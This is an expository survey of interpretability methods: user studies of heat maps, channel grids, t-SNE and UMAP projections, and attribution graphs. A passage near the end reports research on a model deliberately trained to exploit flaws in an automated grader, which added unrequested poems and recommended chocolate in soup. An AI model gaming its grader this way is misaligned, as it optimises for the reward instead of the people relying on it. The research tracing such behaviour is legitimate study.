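Reading a heat map takes several steps, and a person can go wrong at any of them. In an example from *See What I Mean?* (2025), a viewer looks at a map for a photograph of a tench, a kind of fish. The viewer first notices the most prominent red area, then has to work out what red means and combine that with knowledge of the model, its training images and the method used to draw the map.

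Three studies from 2021 and 2022 measured how well people do with heat maps, using image models that are now old. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online experiments with 950 participants, 50 in each. Most had little experience with machine learning. In one task, people saw a model's prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible predictions for the same photograph, each with its own heat map, and chose which one they thought was correct and which one they thought the model had picked. The researchers hid the class names and used bird species so that people would have to rely on the maps.

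These are the results for Grad-CAM on the bird photographs:

| What participants did | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| Found the correct class among four | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Found the model's choice among four | 69.2% | 53.6% |

People believed the model's wrong predictions almost as often as its right ones. When the model was wrong, they found the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing (25%). Part of the problem is the maps themselves and not how people read them, since a faithful map of a wrong prediction can look as sensible as a map of a right one. The last row is closer to a test of how well people read the maps. They did better than chance there but still made many mistakes.

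A model called BagNet makes one heat map for each class, adds up the values in each map and predicts the class with the highest total. Its maps are therefore faithful by construction, and a viewer can find its prediction by picking the map with the most red and least blue. Even so, participants found the prediction only 50.4% of the time when the model was right about the bird and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that the maps for the leading classes looked too similar.

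Participants also tended to overestimate how well they were doing. Their average rating of their own understanding was 3.8 out of 5 after the task and fell to 3.5 when they saw their scores. The study is limited because it compared participants' performance with chance rather than with a group who saw no maps, and because none of the tasks involved bird experts.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heat maps helped people learn to predict a model's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and included a group that saw no maps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. The new images had no maps, so merely finding the maps convincing would not improve a participant's predictions.

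Heat maps helped people predict a model's answers in some tasks but not others. In the first task, a model told huskies from wolves by the background, and half of the answers that participants saw were wrong, so knowing about dogs was little help. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's answers correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had studied no maps. In the second task, a model separated two families of leaves that beginners find hard to tell apart. Plain gradient maps helped most there. People who had studied them predicted 88.7% of answers correctly in the second round, compared with 76.8% for people who had studied no maps, but the gap narrowed to 82.4% against 78.6% in the third. The third task used a general image model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six kinds of map improved people's predictions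 of its answers.

A control group in each task studied maps of eye-catching areas, drawn without reference to the model. On the husky task, this group did slightly worse than people who saw no maps, so the benefit of the real maps didn't come merely from looking more closely at the pictures.

Colin and colleagues then looked for an explanation of the fox result. The maps' scores on a standard faithfulness test didn't predict how useful they were to people. Their usefulness seemed to depend instead on how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. A map can show that a model relied on an animal's ears, but not whether it responded to their length, their colour or how pointed they were. Knowing that the model relied on the snow was enough with huskies and wolves, but the location was the same for both kinds of fox, so people needed to know what the model had detected there. A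 feature label could supply that information if it is accurate.

The husky result is encouraging for anyone hoping to correct models, since the maps helped people discover an unexpected flaw. A 2022 user study by Adebayo and colleagues is less encouraging. They showed 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, explanations of a model that identified dog breeds. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend deploying it. Only some were told that the model might rely on spurious cues.

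Among people without the warning, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw heat maps made with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. The maps made people more doubtful, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and the median with SmoothGrad was still 3 among people who had the warning. Only people who had both the warning and a different tool, TCAV, rejected the flawed model, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept chosen in advance, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects the right concept.

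*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious cues. It proposes a common score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation can do this. Even with a perfect method, though, a heat map can only colour what is in the image, so someone who happens to inspect X-rays without tags will never see a tag highlighted.

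More recent studies have mostly set people different tasks:

- In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate explanations. They could pick up to three or decline to answer.
- In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw a heat map beside a partly masked image and named the object, then chose the map they found clearest and most accurate.
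- In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants from 21 countries looked at maps of photographs containing at least two objects and said which one the model was focusing on.
- In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the model's answer.

The two-object task tests whether people can read a heat map, because the viewer has a specific target to identify. Naming a masked object is less informative, since people can recognise a dog from a visible ear without learning anything about the model. Trust ratings are less informative still, because HIVE's participants readily believed wrong predictions. None of these tasks requires people to catch a mistaken prediction, predict the model's output on new images or notice an unexpected cue, so even excellent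 scores would not change the older findings on those abilities.

### A grid of channels and images

A grid is more useful than a saliency map for deciding which of a model's units to change, because a saliency map explains only one prediction at a time. *ChannelExplorer*, by Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, describes a 2026 tool for image models that draws such a grid for any layer a user selects. The rows are channels and the columns are images, grouped by class.

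To fill in a cell, the tool reduces all of a channel's activations for an image to one number. By default, it ignores signs, discards values below an automatically chosen threshold and adds up the rest. If a channel responds to every picture of a tiger shark and to little else, it leaves a dark stripe across the tiger-shark columns. The tool sorts the rows by how much each channel's values differ between classes, so channels with clear stripes appear at the top. Clicking on a cell opens an activation map, which shows where in that image the channel was active.

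The summary simplifies the view, but the grid gives a strongly negative response the same colour as a strongly positive one. This affects the channels that contain negative values, which make up about 19% of those in InceptionV3, the image model in most of the examples. The grid also becomes hard to read with more than about 50 images. A second heat map compares pairs of images. Its colour shows the number of channels that are among the most active for both images, divided by the number that are among the most active for either.

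At the bottom of the grid for one of InceptionV3's last layers, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found channels that responded to the borders or corners of images, regardless of subject. When they removed up to 74% of that layer's channels, the model's average precision on 50,000 test images fell from 0.500 to 0.498. This is useful for anyone who wants a smaller model, although two standard automatic methods for removing weights performed about as well in a comparison on another network.

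The article calls the participants in its user evaluation experts. They were nine graduate students who had taken a course in deep learning, three of them from fields outside computer science. Each spent an hour with one of the researchers and completed four tasks on 25 images from five classes. The participants largely agreed. For example, all nine said that white sharks and tiger sharks were the most easily confused pair, and all nine traced confusion between classes to a similar range of layers. The study had no comparison tool, and the researchers acknowledge that there was no single correct answer, so it could measure little beyond agreement.

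The last task came closest to testing whether people can use the display to correct a model. The students looked for channels that activated wrongly, and everyone chose from the bottom half of the grid. The researchers removed all of the chosen channels, and the model's performance didn't change. They count this as a success, but the tool had already sorted the least distinctive channels to the bottom, and the other experiment suggests that most of a late layer's channels can be removed with little loss. Removing a channel that was misleading the model should also have improved its predictions. A stronger test would compare these removals with removing the same number of channels at random. It would also count the model's mistakes on new images, including images from classes the students never saw, since a channel that looks useless for sharks and cats may be important for something else.

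## Two-dimensional plots

A scatter plot can show far more items than a grid of channels and images because each item is only a dot. Depending on the plot, the dots represent either inputs, such as photographs, positioned by their activation vectors, or features, positioned by their directions. Both kinds of plot reduce hundreds or thousands of coordinates to two. The resulting placement is called a projection, and projection error is any mismatch between the distances or neighbours on the plot and those in the original space.

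### Preserving spread or distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most. It then finds the direction, at right angles to the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and uses the two as axes. If x̂ᵢ is the part of point xᵢ that lies in the plane of those axes, PCA minimises the squared error from leaving out the rest:

Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²

If two points are far apart on a plot of the first two principal components, they are at least as far apart in the original space, but points that overlap may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. Each axis accounts for a known share of the total variance, so the amount left out can be calculated. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) includes a plot of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language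 model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. The first two components accounted for 6.6% of the variance, so the plot left out most of what distinguished the paragraphs. For a set of mouse brain cells, the figure was 49.1%. Some interfaces also offer such components as sliders.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) tries to preserve the distance between every pair of points. If dᵢⱼ is the original distance between points i and j, and d̂ᵢⱼ is their distance on the plot, MDS minimises a total called stress, added up over all pairs:

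stress = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)²

In weighted versions, people can adjust the feature weights in the distance, sometimes by dragging the points.

Stress usually can't reach zero. Four points all at distance 1 from one another form a pyramid with triangular sides, which fits in three dimensions but not on a plane. If we put the points at the corners of a square with sides of 1, four of the six distances are right, but the two diagonals are 1.41. The stress is 2 × 0.41², or about 0.34. Shrinking the sides to 0.85 halves the stress but makes all six distances wrong. In both squares each point seems to have two close neighbours and one more distant one, although the original points were all equally close.

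Each additional point that is equally far from all the others requires another dimension. AI models' activation spaces seem to hold many nearly perpendicular features, and two perpendicular directions of length 1 are always √2 apart, whatever they represent. A large dictionary of mostly unrelated features is therefore a large set of points at nearly equal distances. De Bodt and colleagues found that the distances between the Wikipedia paragraphs were also so similar that MDS produced a blur.

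### Preserving neighbours

Newer methods are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, not to preserve large distances. The best known are t-SNE, from 2008, and UMAP, from 2018.

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. The probability that point i would pick point j as a neighbour is

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where k runs over all the points except i. The user sets a number called the perplexity, roughly how many close neighbours each point should have, and the method adjusts σᵢ for each point to match. It then combines pⱼ|ᵢ and pᵢ|ⱼ into one value for the pair, Pᵢⱼ. On the plot, where the points have positions yᵢ, the closeness of a pair is 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), and dividing by the total for all pairs gives Qᵢⱼ. t-SNE moves the dots around to minimise

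Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

This formula penalises separating true neighbours more than placing distant points close together. If a pair has P = 0.1 but the plot gives it only Q = 0.01, it adds 0.23 to the total. If the values are reversed, the pair's own term is slightly negative, −0.02, and the only penalty comes from leaving other pairs a smaller share of Q.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives every link a strength vᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. It computes a matching strength wᵢⱼ from the positions on the plot. As Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, it then minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of links, which amounts to minimising

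Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ))]

The first term penalises a plot for separating neighbours, and the second for putting unrelated points together. De Bodt and colleagues compare both methods to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods produced clusters for recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics.

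Even this more modest goal is often impossible to meet in full. Suppose neighbours must always be less than 1 cm apart on the plot, and all other pairs at least 1 cm apart. If a feature has six neighbours that are not neighbours of one another, their dots must all be less than 1 cm from the feature's dot but at least 1 cm from each other. A plane has room for only five such dots. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, proved that for the overwhelming majority of possible neighbour patterns, the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the number of points. Data with clear clusters typically have the same problem. The theorem doesn't measure how bad any particular plot is, since real data may have a pattern that needs fewer dimensions.

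### Cluster size, gaps and position

Tight clusters separated by white space look like distinct categories, and readers may interpret their sizes and positions as they would on a map. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested such readings in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, using artificial data whose true shape they knew.

In one test with two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, t-SNE drew them at about the same size. This happens because t-SNE uses a smaller σᵢ where points are dense and a larger one where they are sparse. A wide cluster of activations in a t-SNE plot therefore doesn't show that the model represents a topic in a more varied way.

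**Gaps between clusters.** In a set of three clusters of 50 points, one pair was five times as far apart as another. The plot showed this correctly at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave a good result.

A t-SNE plot can show clusters that don't exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points at random from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot appeared to show dramatic clusters. At 30, it showed an evenly filled disc, which is closer to the truth. They recommend comparing plots at several perplexities and repeating runs, because some data produce a different plot each time.

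Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that a single plot can't reveal how strong the clusters in the data are. Suppose we add a constant C to every squared distance in the data. This multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for pⱼ|ᵢ by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The probabilities don't change, so neither do the possible plots. For example, if two points in the same cluster are 1 apart and two in different clusters are 3 apart, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 gives 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. The plot still shows the clusters as clearly as before, even though they have almost disappeared from the data.

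Nearly identical data can also produce strikingly different plots. Bergam and colleagues showed this by starting with 200 points at equal distances from one another and changing the squared distances by about 1%. They chose these changes deliberately, so ordinary noise might have less effect. But the distances in a large set of unrelated features are also nearly equal, so people should be especially cautious about clusters in a plot of such features.

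t-SNE also hides extreme outliers. Bergam and colleagues proved that it cannot place one point much farther away than all the rest, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. Jeon and colleagues nevertheless list finding outliers among the tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, along with finding neighbours and clusters. They consider the methods unsuitable for judging distances, density or how well a model separates two classes. The last of these is a common use of activation plots.

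The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning, and de Bodt and colleagues advise removing their labels and tick marks. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a tool that uses UMAP to map data analyses, ranks the features of a plot by how far people can trust them. Close neighbours are the most reliable, followed by cluster membership, large gaps and absolute position. A large gap supports the conclusion that two items are unrelated, but not that they are twice as unrelated as another pair.

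### The dispute in biology

The most thorough argument against these plots comes from biology, where each dot is usually a cell, positioned according to the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023) argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that such plots do more harm than good, even for a first look at data.

They began with close neighbours, the relation that t-SNE and UMAP are supposed to preserve. For each cell, they compared its 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data, using the Jaccard distance:

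1 − (neighbours on both lists) / (neighbours on either list)

The average was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same, so a typical cell lost more than half of its true neighbours. *Ptolemy*'s top-ranked reading is less reliable than its rank suggests.

Chari and Pachter also gave examples of wrong conclusions that biologists could draw from judging these plots by eye. In one, two methods for merging data from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but on UMAP plots one method seemed to have mixed them thoroughly and the other to have kept them apart.

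The best-known demonstration in "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" is a program called Picasso, which arranges cells in any shape the user likes, such as an elephant. The distances between cell types, and the spread within each type, matched the original data about as well in the elephant as in t-SNE and UMAP plots.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *the art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both measured only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. In their own test, a classifier that predicted a cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the plot was right more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time with the elephant or PCA. They repeated the test on simulated cells with known types, because the original labels came from clustering, and reached the same conclusion.

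Lause and colleagues conceded part of the original criticism. Every method kept fewer than 40% of the exact nearest neighbours. The dots around a cell are usually the right kind of cell, but often not the cells that were closest to it in the original data. Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use them for further calculations.

They still disagree about using the plots for exploration. Lause and colleagues support using them to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 that includes Kobak and one of UMAP's inventors, take the same view and say that a plot helped them notice clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. The reply makes a good case that t-SNE and UMAP plots are not arbitrary. It doesn't resolve the problem in the merging example, since a plot can group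 cell types well and still give a false impression of how two experiments mix.

A plot of a model's features may correctly place a feature among others about food, but the one plotted nearest to it may not be the most similar. Someone deciding which features to adjust together should look up each feature's nearest neighbors in the original space.

### Plots of a model's internals

Google's Embedding Projector, which Smilkov and colleagues released in 2016, uses PCA or t-SNE to plot a model's vectors. When a user clicks on a dot, it lists the nearest neighbours by their distances in the original space. The list doesn't depend on the projection, so the user can check the plot against it.

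The Activation Atlas (Carter and colleagues, 2019) replaced the dots with pictures. The researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, took one activation vector from a random position in each and laid the vectors out on a plane. They divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each square and generated an image that would produce roughly that average. On the resulting map, fur might gradually give way to feathers. The layout determines both where a picture appears and which vectors are averaged to make it. If a projection puts unrelated vectors in one square, their average may not represent anything the model uses.

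The atlas suggested that the model told woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. The researchers found evidence of this flaw by editing a photograph of a frying pan: adding noodles could change the model's answer to "wok".

More recent plots often show the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies UMAP to such directions in models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, and treats the plots as exploratory only. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied UMAP to feature directions from two models trained on gene activity in single cells, which produced shapeless clouds. The average cosine between the directions was 0.0007, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The features were still related by which ones were active together, so the study drew a graph of that instead.

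*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows a UMAP plot and a graph side by side. The tool covers about 65,000 features at each of 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Plotting them all would be overwhelming, so the user starts with a list of concepts, such as animals and foods, and the tool retrieves the features whose labels match. The plot groups features by their directions, rather than by the meaning of their labels as the map in ConceptViz does.

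To build the graph, the tool picks some features as centres and draws a ball of a fixed radius around each in the original space, until the balls cover every feature. Each ball becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their balls share a feature. The links depend on the radius but not on a projection, because the tool finds them in the original space.

The UMAP plot and the graph sometimes disagreed. Two features about music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space and shared a node in the graph, but the UMAP plot distorted the distance between them. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters of concepts where the graph showed several smaller ones. One node in the graph connected food to animals because it contained features for sugar, honey and bees. These are selected examples. Yan and colleagues note that their tool, like ConceptViz, depends on the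 quality of the automated labels.

### How accurately people read projections

People can draw a wrong conclusion from a two-dimensional plot because the plot distorts the data or because they misread it, and studies with people usually measure both sources of error together. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) had 60 people, mostly graduate students, look at plots of eight datasets, produced with 12 dimensionality reduction methods. The dots were grey, and participants drew loops around the clusters they chose. The researchers compared the selected points with the dataset's own categories or with distances and densities in the original space.

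The table gives precision, the share of selected points that belonged to the correct cluster.

| Task | Average of 12 methods | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clusters | 69% | 89% (UMAP) |
| Find the cluster that contains a given point | 67% | 86% (UMAP) |
| Find the cluster nearest to a given one | 32% | 44% (UMAP) |
| Find the densest cluster | 29% | 41% (t-SNLE, a linear relative of t-SNE) |

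People were much better at finding clusters than at comparing them. The researchers had expected PCA to do best on distances because it preserves more of the overall layout, but its precision was only 39%, so switching to PCA is not a simple fix for misleading gaps.

The good results probably overstate how well people would do with a model's activations. The researchers chose datasets whose clusters were visible in at least one projection, and another group of 20 people picked the best settings for each method after learning how many clusters there were. Someone exploring a new layer has no such help. The study also didn't include data without clusters, so it didn't measure how often people would mistake apparent clusters, like those in Wattenberg and colleagues' random noise, for real ones.

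Participants liked UMAP plots best and t-SNE second best, and their preferences broadly matched how well they found clusters with each method. This could encourage people to trust the same plots when judging distances. De Bodt and colleagues report that the few existing user studies found that people treat the methods as black boxes and prefer eye-catching plots.

Practice outside the laboratory raises similar concerns. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists widely used PCA to look for clusters, although it is poorly suited to this, and commonly interpreted gaps on plots that don't preserve them. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis tools and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection.

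### Marking the unreliable parts of a plot

Some measures give a whole plot one score. Trustworthiness, for which *Novel Online Dimensionality Reduction Method* gives the formula, counts false neighbours:

trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

Here n is the number of points and k the number of neighbours to check. The inner sum covers the points that are among i's k nearest on the plot but not in the original space, and rᵢⱼ is j's true rank among i's neighbours. A false neighbour whose true rank is 500 therefore adds a larger penalty than one whose rank is 12. A companion measure, continuity, counts true neighbours that the plot has moved away.

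A plot can have high average trustworthiness even if one region is badly wrong. In a plot of 100 points with k = 10, suppose that five points have only false neighbours, with an average true rank of 60, and that the other 95 have none. The sum is 5 × 10 × (60 − 10) = 2,500, and the trustworthiness is still 0.97, so someone studying one of those five points could not tell from the score that its neighbours are false.

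Newer tools mark errors where they occur on the plot. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a method that flags dubious points by comparing the plot with one made from shuffled data. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a package that draws small ellipses on the plot to show where and in which direction the projection has stretched or compressed the data. The package also marks worse errors, where the projection has broken up neighbourhoods or pushed distant points together.

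*LayerFlow* (2025) applies the idea to language models, plotting their vectors layer by layer. It can draw lines from each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, so a long line connects points that are close in that space but far apart on the plot. It can also outline clusters found in the original space beside those found on the plot, and show the distances in both as heat maps.

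Such cues may work better than written advice. Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use projections and eight who study them, and concluded that years of published warnings about t-SNE and UMAP had done little to stop their misuse. Several users regarded the two methods as "immune to criticism". Jeon and colleagues suggest having software guide the choice of method and settings, but worry that full automation would discourage people from learning what a projection can show.

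## Graphs of how features affect one another

A plot can suggest that two features are related, but someone about to change one of them needs to know what will happen to the other. Some graphs, with features as nodes and a relation between them as lines, make it possible to predict this. However, graphs that look alike may show different relations, and only one kind of relation supports such a prediction.

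### Similarity, co-activation and causation

In a similarity graph, a line joins two features with similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine:

cos(φᵢ, φⱼ) = (φᵢ · φⱼ) / (‖φᵢ‖ ‖φⱼ‖)

Yan and colleagues' graph of music albums, foods and animals is of this kind, since it links features that are close in the original space. A "Texas" feature and a "California" feature might have similar directions because both concern US states, but turning one off wouldn't necessarily affect the other.

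In a co-activation graph, a line joins two features that are often active on the same tokens. If one feature is active on 80 tokens, another on 60 and both on 40, their overlap is 40 out of the 100 tokens on which at least one is active, or 0.4. A third feature may cause the overlap. If "Dallas" activates both "Texas" and "large cities", those two will often be active together, but turning off "Texas" won't change "large cities".

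In an attribution graph, an arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another's activation on a particular input. Turning off the first feature should therefore lower the second's activation by about that amount. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for drawing these graphs, which many other groups have since adopted.

A single causal graph for all inputs would be more convenient, and Ameisen and colleagues tried to draw one from "virtual weights", the part of the connection between two features that stays the same for every input. This is difficult because millions of features share the same running vector and interfere with one another, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to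 features with no clear relation to games.

Multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together removed many unrelated links. But it also made some links with extremely small virtual weights prominent, and it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so their link disappears from the graph. Most published work therefore uses graphs of a single prompt.

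### Building an attribution graph

Tracing one feature's effect on another is hard partly because each neuron passes its total input through a nonlinear function. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this problem by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to replace the neurons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input. Each feature reads the running vector at one layer and can add to the predicted neuron output at that layer and every later one.

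The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active for each token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token.

The researchers replace the model's neurons with the transcoder to get a "replacement model" made of readable features. On its own, the replacement model matches the original only roughly. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, because the researchers kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

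To match the original model more closely, they adjust the substitute for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention weights and the factors that rescale the running vector, and hold both fixed in the substitute. They also add back any difference between the transcoder's prediction and the neurons' real output. These corrections make the substitute's output exactly match the original's on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

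The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and the corrections, which are called error nodes. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so anyone tracing the computation backwards has to stop there.

The weight of an arrow from a source s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = Σ dₛᵀ J eₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the source s, dₛ is the direction s adds to a layer's output, and eₜ is the direction the target t responds to. J describes how the fixed parts of the network carry a change from that output to t's input, and the sum runs over the layers where s adds something before t takes its input. The formula is an activation times a weight, like a contribution in the review scorer, except that w depends on the prompt's attention weights.

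The weights on a feature's incoming arrows add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 2.0 from "Dallas", 0.6 from "state" and −0.4 from an error node, for a total of 2.2. If the feature's activation equals its total input above a threshold of 1.0 and is zero otherwise, its activation is 2.2. Without "Dallas", the total would be 0.2, so the activation would be zero. That is a drop of 2.2, slightly more than the weight of 2.0 on the arrow from "Dallas".

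A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. The program ignores the arrows' signs and rescales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along every path to the output and adds up the paths. If A is the table of rescaled weights, the total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

For example, if one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of the answer's input, the first has an influence of 0.2 on the answer through that path. By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of the influence in the graph that remains. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 of the arrows.

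Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, the 18-layer model had to complete an acronym for the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the features as one. They also tried clustering, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

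### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its introductory example, the model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital, or used a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

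In the graph, one path runs from the "Dallas" features to a group for Texas, then to a group that promotes the word "Austin". The word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals in general, and this group also feeds into "Austin". Direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" form a shortcut.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" group became less active and the model named other state capitals. The group for capitals in general barely changed, as the graph predicted. When they suppressed that group instead, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

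For a more demanding test, the researchers drew a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. They then suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some required a stronger intervention.

Graphs can also help researchers trace unwanted behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader. For example, the grader supposedly preferred poems followed by a second poem about the task. Graphs of the resulting behaviour included features for these flaws. On one prompt, suppressing the features cut the probability of the extra poem from about 48% to 12%.

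The same model also recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The graph for that answer showed only a weak path from the grader features and stronger paths from general cooking features. Suppressing the grader features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but the graph suggests that much of the habit would remain elsewhere in the model.

### How well graphs predict the effect of an edit

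To check a graph, researchers multiply a feature's activation by a number, often negative, and calculate how this changes the neurons' output over a range of layers. They hold the outputs in that range at the new values and run the original model from there. This avoids counting the feature's effect twice. But with attention fixed, the feature's direct effect on its neighbours within the range is almost certain to match the graph, so the informative results are the later effects, especially on the model's answer.

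A graph's predictions often match the results of interventions only approximately. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a path for the last digit with a path for the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which is consistent with the model adding 9 and 9 as the final digits. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two paths but did not predict the exact result.

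Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They turned off every feature in each graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. This supports using a graph to decide which features matter most, but not to estimate the size or direction of an effect, because the test used ranks and ignored signs.

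The graph's predictions also get worse for layers further from the edit. When the researchers made the same change in the substitute model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer. Predictions about the final layers are therefore less reliable when the edit is made early in the model.

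A standard graph also assumes that the same features will stay active after an edit. Li (2026) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, using pairs of autoencoders on neighbouring layers of small language models. These autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features for each token, for example the top 16 of 32,768. When Li turned off one feature, the set of active features in the next layer changed in 74–89% of cases, and the features that entered or left the set accounted for most of the total change.

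On one pair, the standard graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Li reduced this to 0.121 by recalculating which features would be in the top 16. A milder edit, reducing a feature by a tenth, changed the set of active features in only 19–25% of cases.

On a grammar task, however, the corrected graph predicted less accurately how an edit would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. Li found that the features entering and leaving the set implied a larger change than the model made. Some of the abrupt switching therefore seems to come from the autoencoder's cut-off. A graph can be right about the features in a display but wrong about what the model will do, and predicting what the model will do matters more to someone who wants to correct the model.

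### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

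Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of readable features. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that travels only through non-error nodes. If an answer depends on a chain of three steps and errors supply 20% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

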